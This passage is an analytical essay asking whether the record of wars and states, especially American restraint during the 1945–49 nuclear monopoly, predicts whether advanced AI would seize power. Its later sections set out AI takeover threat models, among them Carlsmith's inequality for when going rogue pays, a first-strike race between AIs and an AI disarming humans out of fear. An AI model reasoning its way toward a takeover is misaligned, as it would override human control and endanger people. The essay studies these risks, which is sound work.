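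Hanania's most serious objection is that Allison chose pairs in which one side was already threatening the other. Hanania compares this to finding the most aggressive people in a bar, recording how often they fight, and using the result to predict whether any two strong people will fight. So the 75 percent rate might apply once an AI system and humans are openly competing for control but, like the lists of conquerors, it isn't evidence about whether they would compete at all.

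Allison has rightly conceded that the sample is too small to support claims about laws or regularities. That limit also applies to an article Hanania quotes, in which Allison judges from the historical record that war between China and the United States is more likely than not.

### Catastrophes of every kind

A forecaster can also count disasters other than war. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt counted eleven events since 1500 that each killed at least 1 percent of the world's population within ten years. All were wars, famines or epidemics, and their frequency implies an annual chance of about 2 percent. Steinhardt found that the chance of a catastrophe falls roughly in proportion to its size, so one that kills 10 percent should be a tenth as likely, at 0.2 percent per year. Over 25 years, the chance is about 5 percent.

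Steinhardt then adds another 10 percentage points for AI. This is twice the historical base rate, and it comes from personal judgment about what AI has in common with earlier causes of catastrophe. AI systems can copy themselves, as viruses do, and people have not had time to adapt to them. They may also learn to coordinate in large groups, as armies do. Like Freitas-Groff, Steinhardt treats the safe record of past inventions as a reason for less alarm.

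The historical rate of catastrophes is uncertain. Recorded catastrophes became more frequent after 1500 and again after 1900, probably because people kept better records. They then became much rarer after about 1960. Steinhardt couldn't determine how much the true rate had changed and says more data would help.

### Wars that would leave nobody to count them

If a nuclear war had ended civilization in 1962, nobody would be compiling lists of great-power wars today. Any such list must come from a history without such a war, so the record could make the world look safer than it was. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" and argued that it leads people to underestimate the risk of extinction.

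The size of the effect depends on how many wars would leave no one to count. Let $w$ be the chance of a nuclear war between great powers in a decade, and $f$ the share of such wars that would end all record-keeping. Among the histories that still have someone keeping records, the chance that a decade passed without such a war is

$$\frac{1-w}{1-wf}$$

Suppose $w$ is 20 percent. If every nuclear war left survivors to record it, the chance that people today would look back on eight peaceful decades would be about 17 percent. If one in ten such wars left nobody, the chance would be 20 percent, and if half did, 39 percent. If all of them did, it would be 100 percent, and the peace since 1945 would be worthless as evidence. The problem is therefore minor unless a nuclear war would usually end civilization, which is much worse than killing hundreds of millions of people. It also does not affect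 the rates from before 1945, since no state could then have destroyed everyone.

Clauset's model gives another reason to think the effect is small. Nautilus reports a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, with a very wide range. At that pace, the chance of such a war in eighty years is about 4 percent. But the estimate extrapolates from past wars, most of them fought without nuclear weapons, to a size no war has approached.

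The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes that this bias exists. On this view, our survival is evidence like any other, because it was more likely if the risk was low. Someone who has pulled the trigger of a revolver thirty times and is still alive should suspect that it isn't loaded, even though they couldn't have lived to observe the alternative. If Thomas is right, the 17 percent figure applies whatever the value of $f$, and eight decades without a nuclear war are evidence that the risk was below 20 percent per decade.

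## What the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 shows

For four years after the Second World War, only the United States had nuclear weapons. No other episode comes as close to the situation people fear from AI, in which a single agent has a great advantage over everyone else. The United States did not use its advantage to take over, so this is also a case that a list of conquerors would leave out. But it is evidence of restraint only to the extent that a takeover would have worked.

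### How large the advantage was

The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, dates the monopoly from the first American test on July 16, 1945, to the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949. The table lists the main events alongside the size of the American stockpile, using figures the government later declassified.

| Year | American bombs | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | First test; Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
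| 1946 | 9 | First plans for war with the Soviet Union; Baruch Plan for international control |
| 1947 | 13 | A military board recommends being ready to strike first |
| 1948 | 50 | The CIA forecasts a Soviet bomb, probably by mid-1953 |
| 1949 | 170 | The Harmon Report doubts that bombing would win a war; first Soviet test |

Vaynman and Williams (2005) round the last figure up to 200. The United States built most of these bombs in roughly the last year of its monopoly. The bombs of 1948 weighed about five tons each, and a team of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one. Only about 30 bombers could carry them.

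Those bombers couldn't fly from the United States to Soviet targets and back. The first war plan therefore relied on bases in Britain, Egypt and India, according to military historian Gian Gentile's *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000). The plan also included a ground invasion of the Soviet Union, though the planners hoped bombing would make one unnecessary. They thought the Soviet army could easily overrun much of Western Europe. By 1948 they expected American and British troops to make a fighting retreat and try to hold the Rhine.

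The Harmon Report, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff released in 1949, estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry and kill up to 2.7 million people. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people, ten times as many, in the war it had just won. The report warned that the attacks might unite the population and make people more willing to fight. The plan under review called for 133 bombs, more than twice the stockpile of 1948.

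In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) suggests that the United States might have held a decisive military lead during its nuclear monopoly, or could have built one, but he doesn't say that the monopoly gave it a decisive strategic advantage over all rivals. Readers disagreed about this in Katja Grace's online reading group, *Superintelligence 7* (2014). One thought that the United States could have dominated the world if it had bombed Soviet cities in the first year and quickly built more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities might only have led it to seize the rest of Europe.

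People who think the advantage was decisive can reasonably reply that the stockpile was small partly because the United States demobilized, and that it might have built bombs much faster if it had meant to use them. It also needed only to make the Soviet government surrender, not to destroy the whole country. It is therefore plausible that the United States could have delayed or prevented the Soviet bomb, though with terrible loss of life. Ruling the world would have been much harder, and American forces before 1949 were not enough for that.

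### Proposals to use the bomb

Several people urged the United States to attack the Soviet Union before the Soviet Union could attack it. In a classified memo, Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons. Gentile also quotes Ofstie on "knock[ing] hell out of Moscow with atomic bombs". General Orvil Anderson argued that an enemy commits an act of war as soon as it builds a force intended for America's eventual destruction, a definition that would make an American first strike self-defense.

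In December 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini reached a similar conclusion. It recommended revising "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression" so that the United States could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs did not argue against the proposal, but they considered the choice a political one, so they bracketed the paragraphs containing it for President Truman when they sent the report to the White House.

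Among civilians, the philosopher Bertrand Russell mainly wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy, while the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack it. *Life* magazine later quoted von Neumann as saying in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

Some of the most public appeals for preventive war came only after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said that the United States should pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview soon afterwards, and the head of the Air Force removed him from his post. According to TIME's *Background For War* (1950), the reasoning was that a couple of hundred Soviet bombs could destroy the centers of American industry, however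 many more the United States had, so its effective superiority would probably only shrink.

The American government had meanwhile tried to negotiate. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, a United Nations agency would have controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology, and the United States would have given up its monopoly. The permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their vetoes over penalties for violators. Bostrom explains that Stalin rejected the plan because other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies.

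The two governments also disagreed about the order of the steps. The Americans wanted to keep their bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet government wanted them to destroy the bombs first. Either way, one side would have had to rely on the other's promise, which is the commitment problem that Fearon describes. In April 1950 *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's secret review of American strategy, raised a similar worry, warning that the Soviet Union might accept atomic disarmament and then attack Western Europe with its conventional forces.

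The United States tried to put nuclear weapons under a world authority, but it didn't use its own weapons to force the Soviet Union to agree.

### Restraint, weakness or uncertainty

There are three common explanations for why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly. If American leaders held back mainly because they thought an attack was wrong or politically impossible, we would expect them to reject even a war they thought they could win. If they held back mainly because they thought they couldn't win, they should have become more willing to attack as the stockpile grew. If they held back mainly because they were too unsure about both the war and the monopoly, better information should have changed what they did.

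Truman's account suggests that the United States refrained from preventive war on principle. He wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." But he published this in the 1950s, and Gentile argues that he projected later ideas about deterrence back onto a period when the military was planning to win a nuclear war. The student paper *Containing the Atom* maintains that key policymakers worked between 1945 and 1950 to establish a tradition of not using nuclear weapons. The war plans fit poorly with this view because they all relied on early atomic attacks, though a government can plan to use the bomb in a war that its enemy starts and still refuse to start one itself.

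*NSC 68* is better evidence because officials wrote it for one another at the time. They stated that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force acceptable agreements on the Soviet Union. This supports the restraint reading, because a threat would have demanded much less of the United States than a war. But the officials also estimated that an atomic attack would only open the way to victory in a long war. They argued against starting a war on both practical and moral grounds, because they expected that bombing alone would not make the Soviet government surrender and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

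If either of two reasons would have prevented an attack, the absence of an attack can't show which one mattered. Suppose a government with firm principles would have held back with 99 percent probability, and one without them would have held back with 80 percent probability because it had few bombs and expected a long war. Seeing no attack then multiplies the odds that the government was principled by about 1.24, which raises a starting probability of 50 percent to about 55 percent.

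The years after the monopoly support the restraint explanation more clearly. By 1953 the United States had more than 1,100 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had perhaps 120. The weakness explanation suggests that a growing American arsenal would lead to war, but the American government still did not attack, and it formally ruled out preventive war around the end of 1954. By then, however, the Soviet Union could have answered with nuclear strikes on America's allies.

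Uncertainty about how long the monopoly would last also mattered. Gordin found forecasts that it would end in two years, in twenty years or never. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, gave three different ranges within three months in 1945, the longest of them 15 to 20 years. The United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union. From 1947, Soviet leaders hinted that they already had the secret of the bomb, partly to deter an American strike.

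An American leader who intended to attack could have had good reasons to wait. The United States had 13 bombs in 1947, and in 1948 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union was unlikely to have any until 1953. Waiting a few years would have made an American strike far more powerful, at little apparent risk. In September 1949 that leader would have learned that the monopoly was already over. American inaction before then is therefore weak evidence that the country's leaders would have turned down an easy victory.

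The episode counts against the idea that a declining power always attacks. The United States knew it would eventually lose its monopoly, which gave it the motive for preventive war that Goldstein describes, but it did not start such a war.

### The brakes that an AI might lack

Bostrom uses the monopoly to ask whether an AI with a similar lead would also hold back. If it did not, the result could be what he calls a singleton, a single agency that can solve all major global coordination problems. A singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny or an AI. Bostrom lists several reasons why human groups might not create one when they could, and argues that these might not apply to an AI.

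People and states usually value each additional gain less than the last, so a state won't normally risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of ending up with ten times as much. An agent that valued territory in proportion to its size would be indifferent, because $0.1 \times 10 = 1$. If the value grew only with the square root of the territory, the gamble would be worth $0.1 \times \sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32, and the agent would need about a 32 percent chance of success to accept it. One of Grace's readers applied this to the monopoly, suggesting that the United States would probably have refused a 50 percent chance of world domination if the alternative was destruction, but that an AI that wasn't averse to risk might accept.

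During the American nuclear monopoly, the people who wanted a preventive war against the Soviet Union mostly feared a Soviet attack and were not trying to gain territory. Caution was part of their argument, since they thought an immediate war would be less dangerous than a later one. An AI that was very averse to risk might likewise try to disarm humans because it feared what they would do to it.

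Human decision-makers also follow rules that forbid some actions whatever the benefits, or act out a role they think they should play. Gentile gives the American ideal of never striking first as one reason preventive war did not become policy. But the rule covered only who started a war, not how many civilians died in it, and the Bikini board proposed getting around it by redefining aggression. Bostrom is right that an AI need not have such rules, though that doesn't show that it would lack them. The American case suggests that an agent with rules may look for ways to reinterpret them.

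The next restraint he describes is uncertainty about what would follow a seizure of power. Revolutions often fail to deliver what their leaders promised, which discourages people from taking irreversible steps. A superintelligence might foresee the results more clearly, but greater intelligence helps only if there is evidence, and American leaders were uncertain largely because the Soviet Union kept secrets. An AI might also struggle to tell whether its lead was decisive. The Modern War Institute points out that aircraft could detect radioactive traces of the Soviet test, whereas a rival might reach superintelligence without leaving a comparable sign. Even in 1949, some senior American officials doubted that the monopoly had ended until they saw more evidence.

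Bostrom also describes how conspirators risk being excluded by their own allies. If 60 people out of 100 can seize power and exclude the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can exclude the remaining 25, and 20 of those 35 can exclude the other 15. Everyone has a reason to uphold the existing rules, since anyone might be excluded next. A single unified AI would not face this risk.

There is little sign that internal rivalry restrained the United States, where the president had the authority to decide and the Air Force could remove a general who spoke without permission. The country depended more on people outside its government, since it needed foreign bases and, to fight a war, would have needed millions of soldiers and the support of voters. An AI would be free of this restraint only if it could do without human help, which a lack of internal rivals would not ensure.

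The last restraint on Bostrom's list is the harm that conquest would cause, and the historical record supports it well. He thinks that conquering the world by nuclear war would have caused almost unthinkable moral, economic, political and human harm. He suggests that a country able to disarm all the others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, would be far more tempted to act. He adds that there might not be a good moral objection if the country used its lead to create a fair and representative world government.

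This last point makes American restraint less reassuring. Much of the moral objection to a first strike was to killing millions of people, so a bloodless takeover would remove part of that objection as well as the losses of a war. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* similarly argues that the United States held back because "we weren't psychos", but that a superintelligence might offer a bloodless change of regime, which ordinary people could accept. We can't learn from the years 1945 to 1949 how the United States would have used such an option, because it never had one.

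Slow production also limited what the United States could do with its monopoly, a factor Bostrom leaves off his list. The country needed about four years to go from its first bomb to an arsenal that could threaten seventy cities. Software is much easier to copy, although the copies still need computers to run on. An AI might therefore need a much shorter lead over its rivals.

Bostrom imagines two projects, one six months ahead of the other, that each need a year to go from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. Nine months into its year, each system starts to drive most of its own improvement, and progress becomes very fast. The leader finishes three months before its rival reaches this fast stage, so a six-month lead could be decisive. That conclusion depends on the sudden acceleration Bostrom assumes. If progress were steady, the second project would be halfway to superintelligence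 when the first one finished.

### The monopoly as proof of American restraint

People have recently cited the monopoly as a reason to trust the United States with powerful AI. *The Most Powerful Thing America Ever Did Wasn’t Building the Bomb* (2026), on Joe Huffman's blog, reprints a May 2026 post that claims every earlier empire with such an advantage used it. The post warns that AI will soon give a few people an even greater advantage, and asks whether they should come from the country that rebuilt its enemies. Huffman comments that past performance guarantees nothing but "is the way to bet" without other data.

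The post quotes remarks that the entrepreneur Elon Musk made on the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2023 (*Transcript for Elon Musk*). Musk was discussing whether China was likely to invade other countries, and was not talking about AI. He said that after the war the United States "could have basically taken over the world" without losing soldiers, but had instead helped to rebuild Europe and Japan.

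American war plans contradict the post's claim about soldiers, since they provided for a retreat across Europe and a long war. The rebuilding did happen, but it also gave the United States allies against the Soviet Union. The post is also wrong about earlier empires, because Ming China sent its fleets to much weaker ports and did not annex them.

Bostrom's argument has also become simpler in retelling. *Superintelligent takeover*, a Dialogue Review article based heavily on his chapter, concludes that "quintessentially human considerations" stopped the United States from exploiting its advantage. Bostrom is less sure that the advantage was decisive, and the reasons he lists for American restraint include the damage a nuclear war would do, which would matter to almost any agent that stood to lose from one.

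Even if the United States could easily have won a war and chose not to start one, Huffman's bet rests on one case, which would hardly change the estimate of anyone who already had a fairly firm view of how often powerful agents attack. The post is about which people should control AI, so its evidence is about a human government. To apply it to an AI with its own goals, we would need a reason to think the AI shared whatever held Truman back.

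## Whether states resemble artificial agents in the ways that matter

The very large organization Truman led may be a better comparison for an AI than Truman himself. In 1651 the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* by describing the state as "an Artificiall Man; though of greater stature and strength than the Naturall". *The Handover* (Runciman, 2023) builds on this idea to argue that people made powerful artificial agents before AI, in the form of states and corporations. These too have superhuman powers, and people can't be sure of keeping them under control.

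Runciman thinks the state resembles a machine in some ways. It can act on a scale that no individual can match, it works whoever is in charge, even fools, and people can copy its design. Denmark and South Korea, for example, have little else in common, but both run prosperous modern states. Runciman doesn't think the state is literally a robot or an AI, though. Hobbes never credited it with intelligence, and he thought groups tended to be stupider than the people in them.

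Runciman holds that modern states, which date from the seventeenth century, have more in common with smart machines than with ancient Rome. If he is right, the case for using modern states as precedents is stronger, but the Normans, the mamluks, Cortés's expedition and the early wars on Levy's list no longer count as precedents. Counting from 1700 instead of 1495 lowers the rate of great-power war from 1.21 to 0.61 per decade.

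### What the lack of a higher authority explains

Structural realists in international relations explain what states do by their situation rather than their inner nature. If they are right, an AI in the same situation should behave in much the same way, even if it is very different from a state inside.

Earlier realists traced the struggle for power partly to a human desire to dominate. In his classic Cold War essay *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Kenneth Waltz argues that realism can explain the struggle without that desire. No one stands above states with a monopoly of legitimate force, a condition he calls anarchy, so each state has to protect itself. When one arms for defense, its neighbors feel less safe and arm in turn. They become suspicious and hostile even if they are neither by nature. Waltz points out that tribes, petty principalities, empires, nations and street gangs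 have all fought wars, despite their different customs and beliefs.

Mearsheimer also attributes great-power competition to anarchy. His article *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026) follows that competition from 1800 to the present, and India's World's summary quotes his view that "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete". Gowan explains in *A Calculus of Power* that theorists of Mearsheimer's school treat states as black boxes or billiard balls, whose domestic differences they can ignore.

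This is the best argument for the membership premise, but it applies to an AI only under certain conditions. One is anarchy, the absence of a higher authority. An AI system in a company's data center has an owner who can switch it off and a government that can send the police, so it is not yet in the position of a state. Waltz's street gangs may be a closer comparison, since they live under a government but can't ask it to enforce their deals. The theory would fit better if AI systems became harder for any government to control.

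Waltz also assumes that states want at least to survive. Slenzok argues in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?* that Mearsheimer's version depends on treating national survival as an absolute goal, which is doubtful even for states. East Germany, for example, voted in 1990 to dissolve itself and join West Germany. An AI system might value its own survival highly, only until it had finished a task, or not at all if it expected a similar system to carry on its work.

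Even an AI that met both conditions might stop seeking power once it was secure. According to The National Interest's *The Best Defense*, structural realists disagree about whether states are satisfied with enough power. Waltz thinks sensible leaders seek an appropriate amount, because weakness can invite an attack and too much strength can make other states unite against them. In Mearsheimer's theory, as Gowan describes it, a great power that fails to pursue supremacy puts its survival at risk. An AI that behaved like Waltz's states might leave humans with a good deal of power, while one that behaved like Mearsheimer's would keep seeking more for itself.

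Neither version specifies how often wars occur. Waltz says his theory explains why war keeps recurring but not why any particular war breaks out. Craig (2025) reads both men as claiming that anarchy will someday end in a war among the major powers. That claim would hold whether such wars came every decade or every thousand years.

### Amodei's country of geniuses

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares advanced AI to a new country. He asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as we do, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. One thing a national security adviser should worry about, he writes, is that the country might be hostile and able to dominate the world militarily. He notes that people had the same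 fear about Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union.

Amodei compares powerful AI to a new country of geniuses, mainly to convey how capable it would be. He thinks this country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and that the key question is whether it would. He tries to answer that question with evidence about how AI systems behave, not with the record of past countries. He also warns that the comparison is imperfect, because the geniuses could be anything from completely obedient to alien in their motives. This is a careful use of the analogy because it doesn't depend on how often states attack.

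His choice of countries still affects the reader's impression. Ukraine became independent in 1991 with about 52 million people and about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, and by 1996 it had transferred all the warheads to Russia. Russia had kept control of the launch systems, so Ukraine gave up less than it might seem. But an adviser who thought first of Ukraine would have been much calmer than one who thought first of Nazi Germany.

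### Mortal rulers and disobedient sailors

Runciman compares Hobbes's state to Frankenstein's monster, except that the state's human parts are still alive and take part willingly. They can also refuse, as German sailors did in late October 1918 when they were ordered to sea for a last battle against the British. The mutiny spread from the fleet to the cities, and the Kaiser's abdication followed on November 9.

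Rulers die, too, and their policies may end with them. Prussia was close to defeat in the Seven Years' War when Empress Elizabeth of Russia died in January 1762, and her successor, who admired the Prussian king, made peace. Rulers can also feel pity. Truman halted the atomic bombing of Japan on August 10, 1945, and according to a cabinet member's diary, he said the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Finally, rulers live off their subjects' work, so they usually have something to lose by killing them.

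An AI might have none of these limits. Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful system could run millions of copies of it, so the loss of any one copy would matter little. Copies may also be much less likely than people to refuse an order independently. Suppose an attack needs the cooperation of ten officers, and each has a 20 percent chance of refusing. If they decide separately, the chance that all ten obey is

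$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

If the ten are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 80 percent. This sameness could equally make AI systems safer, because if training had reliably instilled an aversion to killing in one copy, all of them would have it.

Training is a large difference between states and artificial agents. No great power has designed its rival's character before the rivalry began. The mamluks' owners came closest, but they started with boys who already had human needs and ambitions. AI developers can shape a system's motives much more directly, though Amodei says the process is more like growing something than building it.

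Amodei also thinks that AI systems pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from, and that later training selects among them. If so, an AI could have something like pity, but it could also have goals that no government has ever had. One of his examples is a system that concludes it is playing a video game that it can win only by exterminating the other players.

Artificial agents can be copied, which removes a check on aggression that states have, but their training adds a check that states lack. Someone who started from the record of states would therefore not know whether to adjust the rate of conflict up or down.

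### Peace between very unequal parties

States have also mostly fought opponents who could hurt them back. For this reason, Simon Goldstein restricts the argument in *Will AI and humanity go to war* to AI systems with roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little risk. Models of strategic conflict would no longer apply to much stronger ones, he writes, because the stronger side has less to lose from fighting as the gap in power grows, just as these models don't apply to people who step on anthills.

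In his version of the bargaining model, the range of deals both sides would prefer to war equals the share of the pot that war would destroy, so the range is close to zero when war destroys almost nothing.

The terms also get worse for the weaker side, which can get at most what is left after the stronger side receives as much as it expects from a war. The table shows the terms for a pot of 100, with each side counting its own losses as in the earlier examples.

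| Stronger side's chance of winning | Its cost of war | Least it will accept | Most the weaker side can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| 70% | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| 90% | 5 | 85 | 15 |
| 99% | 1 | 98 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 99.89 | 0.11 |

Peace is possible in every row. In the last row, a war is worth 99.9 − 0.01 = 99.89 to the stronger side, so it would still give up as much as 0.11 to avoid fighting. But the weaker side can't insist even on that, because if a war would cost it 5, it could expect 0.1 − 5 = −4.9 from fighting and would be better off accepting nothing.

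A low rate of war therefore doesn't mean that weaker parties get good terms. In June 1940 the Soviet Union sent ultimatums to Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. All three gave in almost without a shot, and within two months they had lost their independence. The Correlates of War project doesn't list this as a war, because there were no battles to count. If AIs became strong enough, humans might also give in without a fight, and a prediction of peace would be correct even though the outcome was bad for humans.

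Small practical burdens can also rule out a deal when the gap is this large. Suppose keeping the peace reduces the stronger side's payoff by 0.2, perhaps because it has to watch for attacks or leave some land unused. Peace is then worth at most 99.8 to it, even if the weaker side gets nothing, while war is worth 99.89. This may explain the anthill example better than the losses from fighting alone, since negotiating with ants would be more trouble than the ants are.

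A small share need not mean poverty, since 0.11 percent of an enormous economy might be plenty. If AIs made the economy a thousand times larger, that share would be worth 110 percent of everything humans had before. However, 0.11 percent is the most the weaker side could get, and it would have to rely on the stronger side's generosity even for that, because its bargaining strength would not secure it.

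Amodei's country of geniuses would probably belong in the middle rows of the table, at least at first. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that Amodei considers only modest gains in capability and implicitly assumes that progress mostly stops there. If progress continued, the two sides could start in the upper rows, where great-power history is a fair guide, and move down to the last row.

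### When a takeover is worth attempting

The power gap also changes what an AI has to weigh before it attacks. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, thinks people often conclude too quickly that instrumental convergence leads to takeover. Even if an AI has some reason to want power, seizing it may not be the best choice overall.

Carlsmith begins with two sets of conditions an AI must meet before the question of whether it would seize power arises. It has to make plans, stick to them and consider plans that involve seizing power. It also has to care about results far enough ahead for the power to be useful. An AI with ten minutes to finish a piece of code might benefit from stealing more computing power, but it may not have time. States nearly always meet these conditions. Carlsmith expects many AI agents to meet them too, because people want agents that can carry out long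 projects, though plenty of useful systems would not.

An AI that meets them still has to decide whether going rogue is worth it. Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could try to steal about $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and if she succeeds, she will have to live abroad under a false name. She may dislike having to lie and steal, and she may dread being caught. She also has to consider how happy she is in her job.

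These considerations fit into one inequality. Let $s$ be the chance of success, $G$ the value of what the agent gains, $I$ its dislike of what it must do to succeed, $F$ the value of trying and failing, and $N$ the value of its best alternative. Going rogue is the better choice when

$$s(G - I) + (1 - s)F > N$$

Suppose an AI values control of the world at 100, minus 10 for the lying and killing needed to get it. It values a failed takeover at 0, because humans would delete it, and carrying on peacefully at 80. If $s$ is its chance of success, it should attempt a takeover only if $90s > 80$, which means $s$ must be above 89 percent. With the same goals, it would carry on peacefully at 85 percent and attempt a takeover at 99.9 percent.

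Making the AI more content helps, but may not be enough if a takeover is very easy. If humans raised the value of a peaceful life to 95, for instance by granting the legal freedoms that Barnett proposes, the AI would not attack even if it were certain to win, because a takeover would be worth only 90 to it. But Carlsmith points out that an AI that can take over very easily will probably have many ways to do it, and may find one that avoids whatever it dislikes. Its dislike of lying and killing would then no longer lower the value of a takeover. A takeover with a 99.9 percent chance of success would be worth 99.9, and humans would have to offer the AI almost everything to keep the peace.

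An AI that was almost certain to succeed at a takeover would have reason to attempt one if it even slightly preferred having control to its best alternative. Carlsmith thinks much of the force of the traditional argument for expecting a takeover comes from imagining such an AI. The argument is much weaker when success is less certain, because fear of failure, dislike of the means and satisfaction with the present can each be enough to prevent an attempt. Nearly every great power in history has faced that uncertainty, including the United States in the 1940s. Their restraint is therefore evidence about how agents behave when they might fail, but only weak evidence about how they would behave if they were almost certain to succeed.

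Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to prevent a takeover, shaping what an AI wants and shaping what it is able to do. Societies use both to prevent crime, by making theft difficult and by teaching children that it's wrong. Structural realism deals almost entirely with ability, because it assumes that all states have similar basic motives and explains their behavior by what their situation allows. Where an AI's situation would allow it to do nearly anything, its behavior depends on what it wants, which structural realism leaves out.

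### One dominant agent or several in balance

Waltz expects other states to arm and form alliances against a state that becomes too strong. When the end of the Cold War left the United States as the only superpower, he predicted that rivals would soon emerge to restore the balance, as Monteiro reports in *Unrest Assured* (2011). China did become a great power, but this took decades.

Monteiro argues in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* that the period after the Cold War, when the United States was the only great power, was not peaceful, especially for the United States. It fought Iraq in 1991, Serbia in 1999, Afghanistan from 2001 and Iraq again from 2003. All were far weaker opponents, and it annexed none of them. This period resembles a world with one dominant AI more closely than nineteenth-century Europe's balance of power does, but it is only one case, and the United States still had to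 worry about other countries' nuclear weapons.

A dominant AI might not allow rivals decades to catch up. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race in which the first powerful AI prepares an attack that would permanently disable all its rivals, while the next AI prepares a defense. If both take equally long to develop, only one AI remains when

$$\text{attack time} < \text{lag} + \text{defense time}$$

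Suppose one AI needs 30 days to prepare an attack. A second AI that starts 15 days later and needs 10 days to build its defense is ready on day 25 and survives. If it starts 25 days later, it is not ready until day 35, which is too late. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also give an example in which the second AI probably starts months later and an attack takes only days. Under the probabilities they assign, a single AI ends up in control with at least a 92 percent chance.

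The United States had a lead of about four years in nuclear weapons, which was not long enough to build an arsenal that could have disabled the Soviet Union. On this model, the outcome depends as much on how long an attack takes to prepare as on the length of the lead. But the model can't show whether the first AI would attack, because it assumes that the AI attacks as soon as it can and that bargaining can't prevent a conflict.

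Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think humans would be safer with several powerful AIs than with one. If each new AI had a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, a single ruling AI would have a 10 percent chance of being friendly. With many AIs, about a tenth would share those values, and humans might gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

The chance that at least one of several AIs is friendly depends on whether they turn out friendly or unfriendly independently of one another. If each of ten independent systems has a 10 percent chance of being friendly, the chance that at least one is friendly is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65 percent. If all ten are copies of one system, or share a flaw because their developers used the same methods, that chance could be as low as 10 percent. Carlsmith adds that a group of AIs might be able to take over even if none of them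 could do so alone.

Waltz, by contrast, thinks two great powers are safer than several. With two, each knows the other is the main threat. With more, states misjudge who will join whom, and a weak ally can drag a strong one into war, as Austria-Hungary did with Germany in 1914. In the two-power world of 1956, the United States could abandon Britain and France over Suez because its own security didn't depend on theirs. This doesn't quite contradict Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, because Waltz is concerned with how often the powers fight, while they ask whether anyone powerful would take the humans' side. They accept that humans could become collateral damage in a long conflict between AIs.

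A peaceful balance of power would not necessarily protect humans either. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves without fighting one another over it, until no Polish state remained. By contrast, the great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839, largely because none of them wanted another to have it, and Belgium stayed out of war until Germany invaded in 1914. Powerful AIs would have a similar reason to protect humans if each feared that another would take what humans had, but not if they could agree on how to divide it, as Poland's neighbors did.

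## How AI systems behave when given a state's decisions

Researchers can also test the comparison directly. Since 2023, several have given language models, the systems behind chatbots, a country to run in a simulated crisis. How closely the models' behavior matches that of past governments would suggest whether the two belong in the same class.

### Replaying 1914

Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, used language models to simulate the outbreak of both world wars and the Warring States period in ancient China. In the 1914 scenario, each of eight agents ran one country. Each agent received a profile of its country's government, forces, resources, old disputes, aims and public mood, then learned of an assassination like the one in Sarajevo. In each round it could mobilize, declare war, propose an alliance or a treaty, send messages or wait. The researchers ran each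 scenario seven times with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, and compared the sixth round with what had happened historically.

A world war broke out in every run. GPT-4's agents scored 78 percent for matching the real alliances of 1914 and 92 percent for mobilizations, but only 55 percent for wars. The war score is the number of wars that occurred in both the game and history, divided by the number that occurred in either. If history has five wars and the game has four, three of which match, the score is 3 out of 6. Austria-Hungary fought Serbia and Russia in all seven runs, while Britain and Germany went to war in only one. The list of real wars leaves out Britain's declaration of war on Germany on August 4, 1914, so the one run with that war lost points for it. GPT-3.5's agents scored 8 percent for wars, and the wars they started included one between Serbia and the United States.

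Hua and colleagues then tried three new openings, running each three times with GPT-4. When the opening was an uneventful day, the countries formed alliances and mobilized but never fought. War followed in one of the three runs that began with a naval incident between Britain and Germany, and in two of the three that began with a clash between Austria-Hungary and Russia. The researchers conclude that a conflict like the First World War was bound to come eventually, but nine short runs, six of them peaceful, are weak evidence for that.

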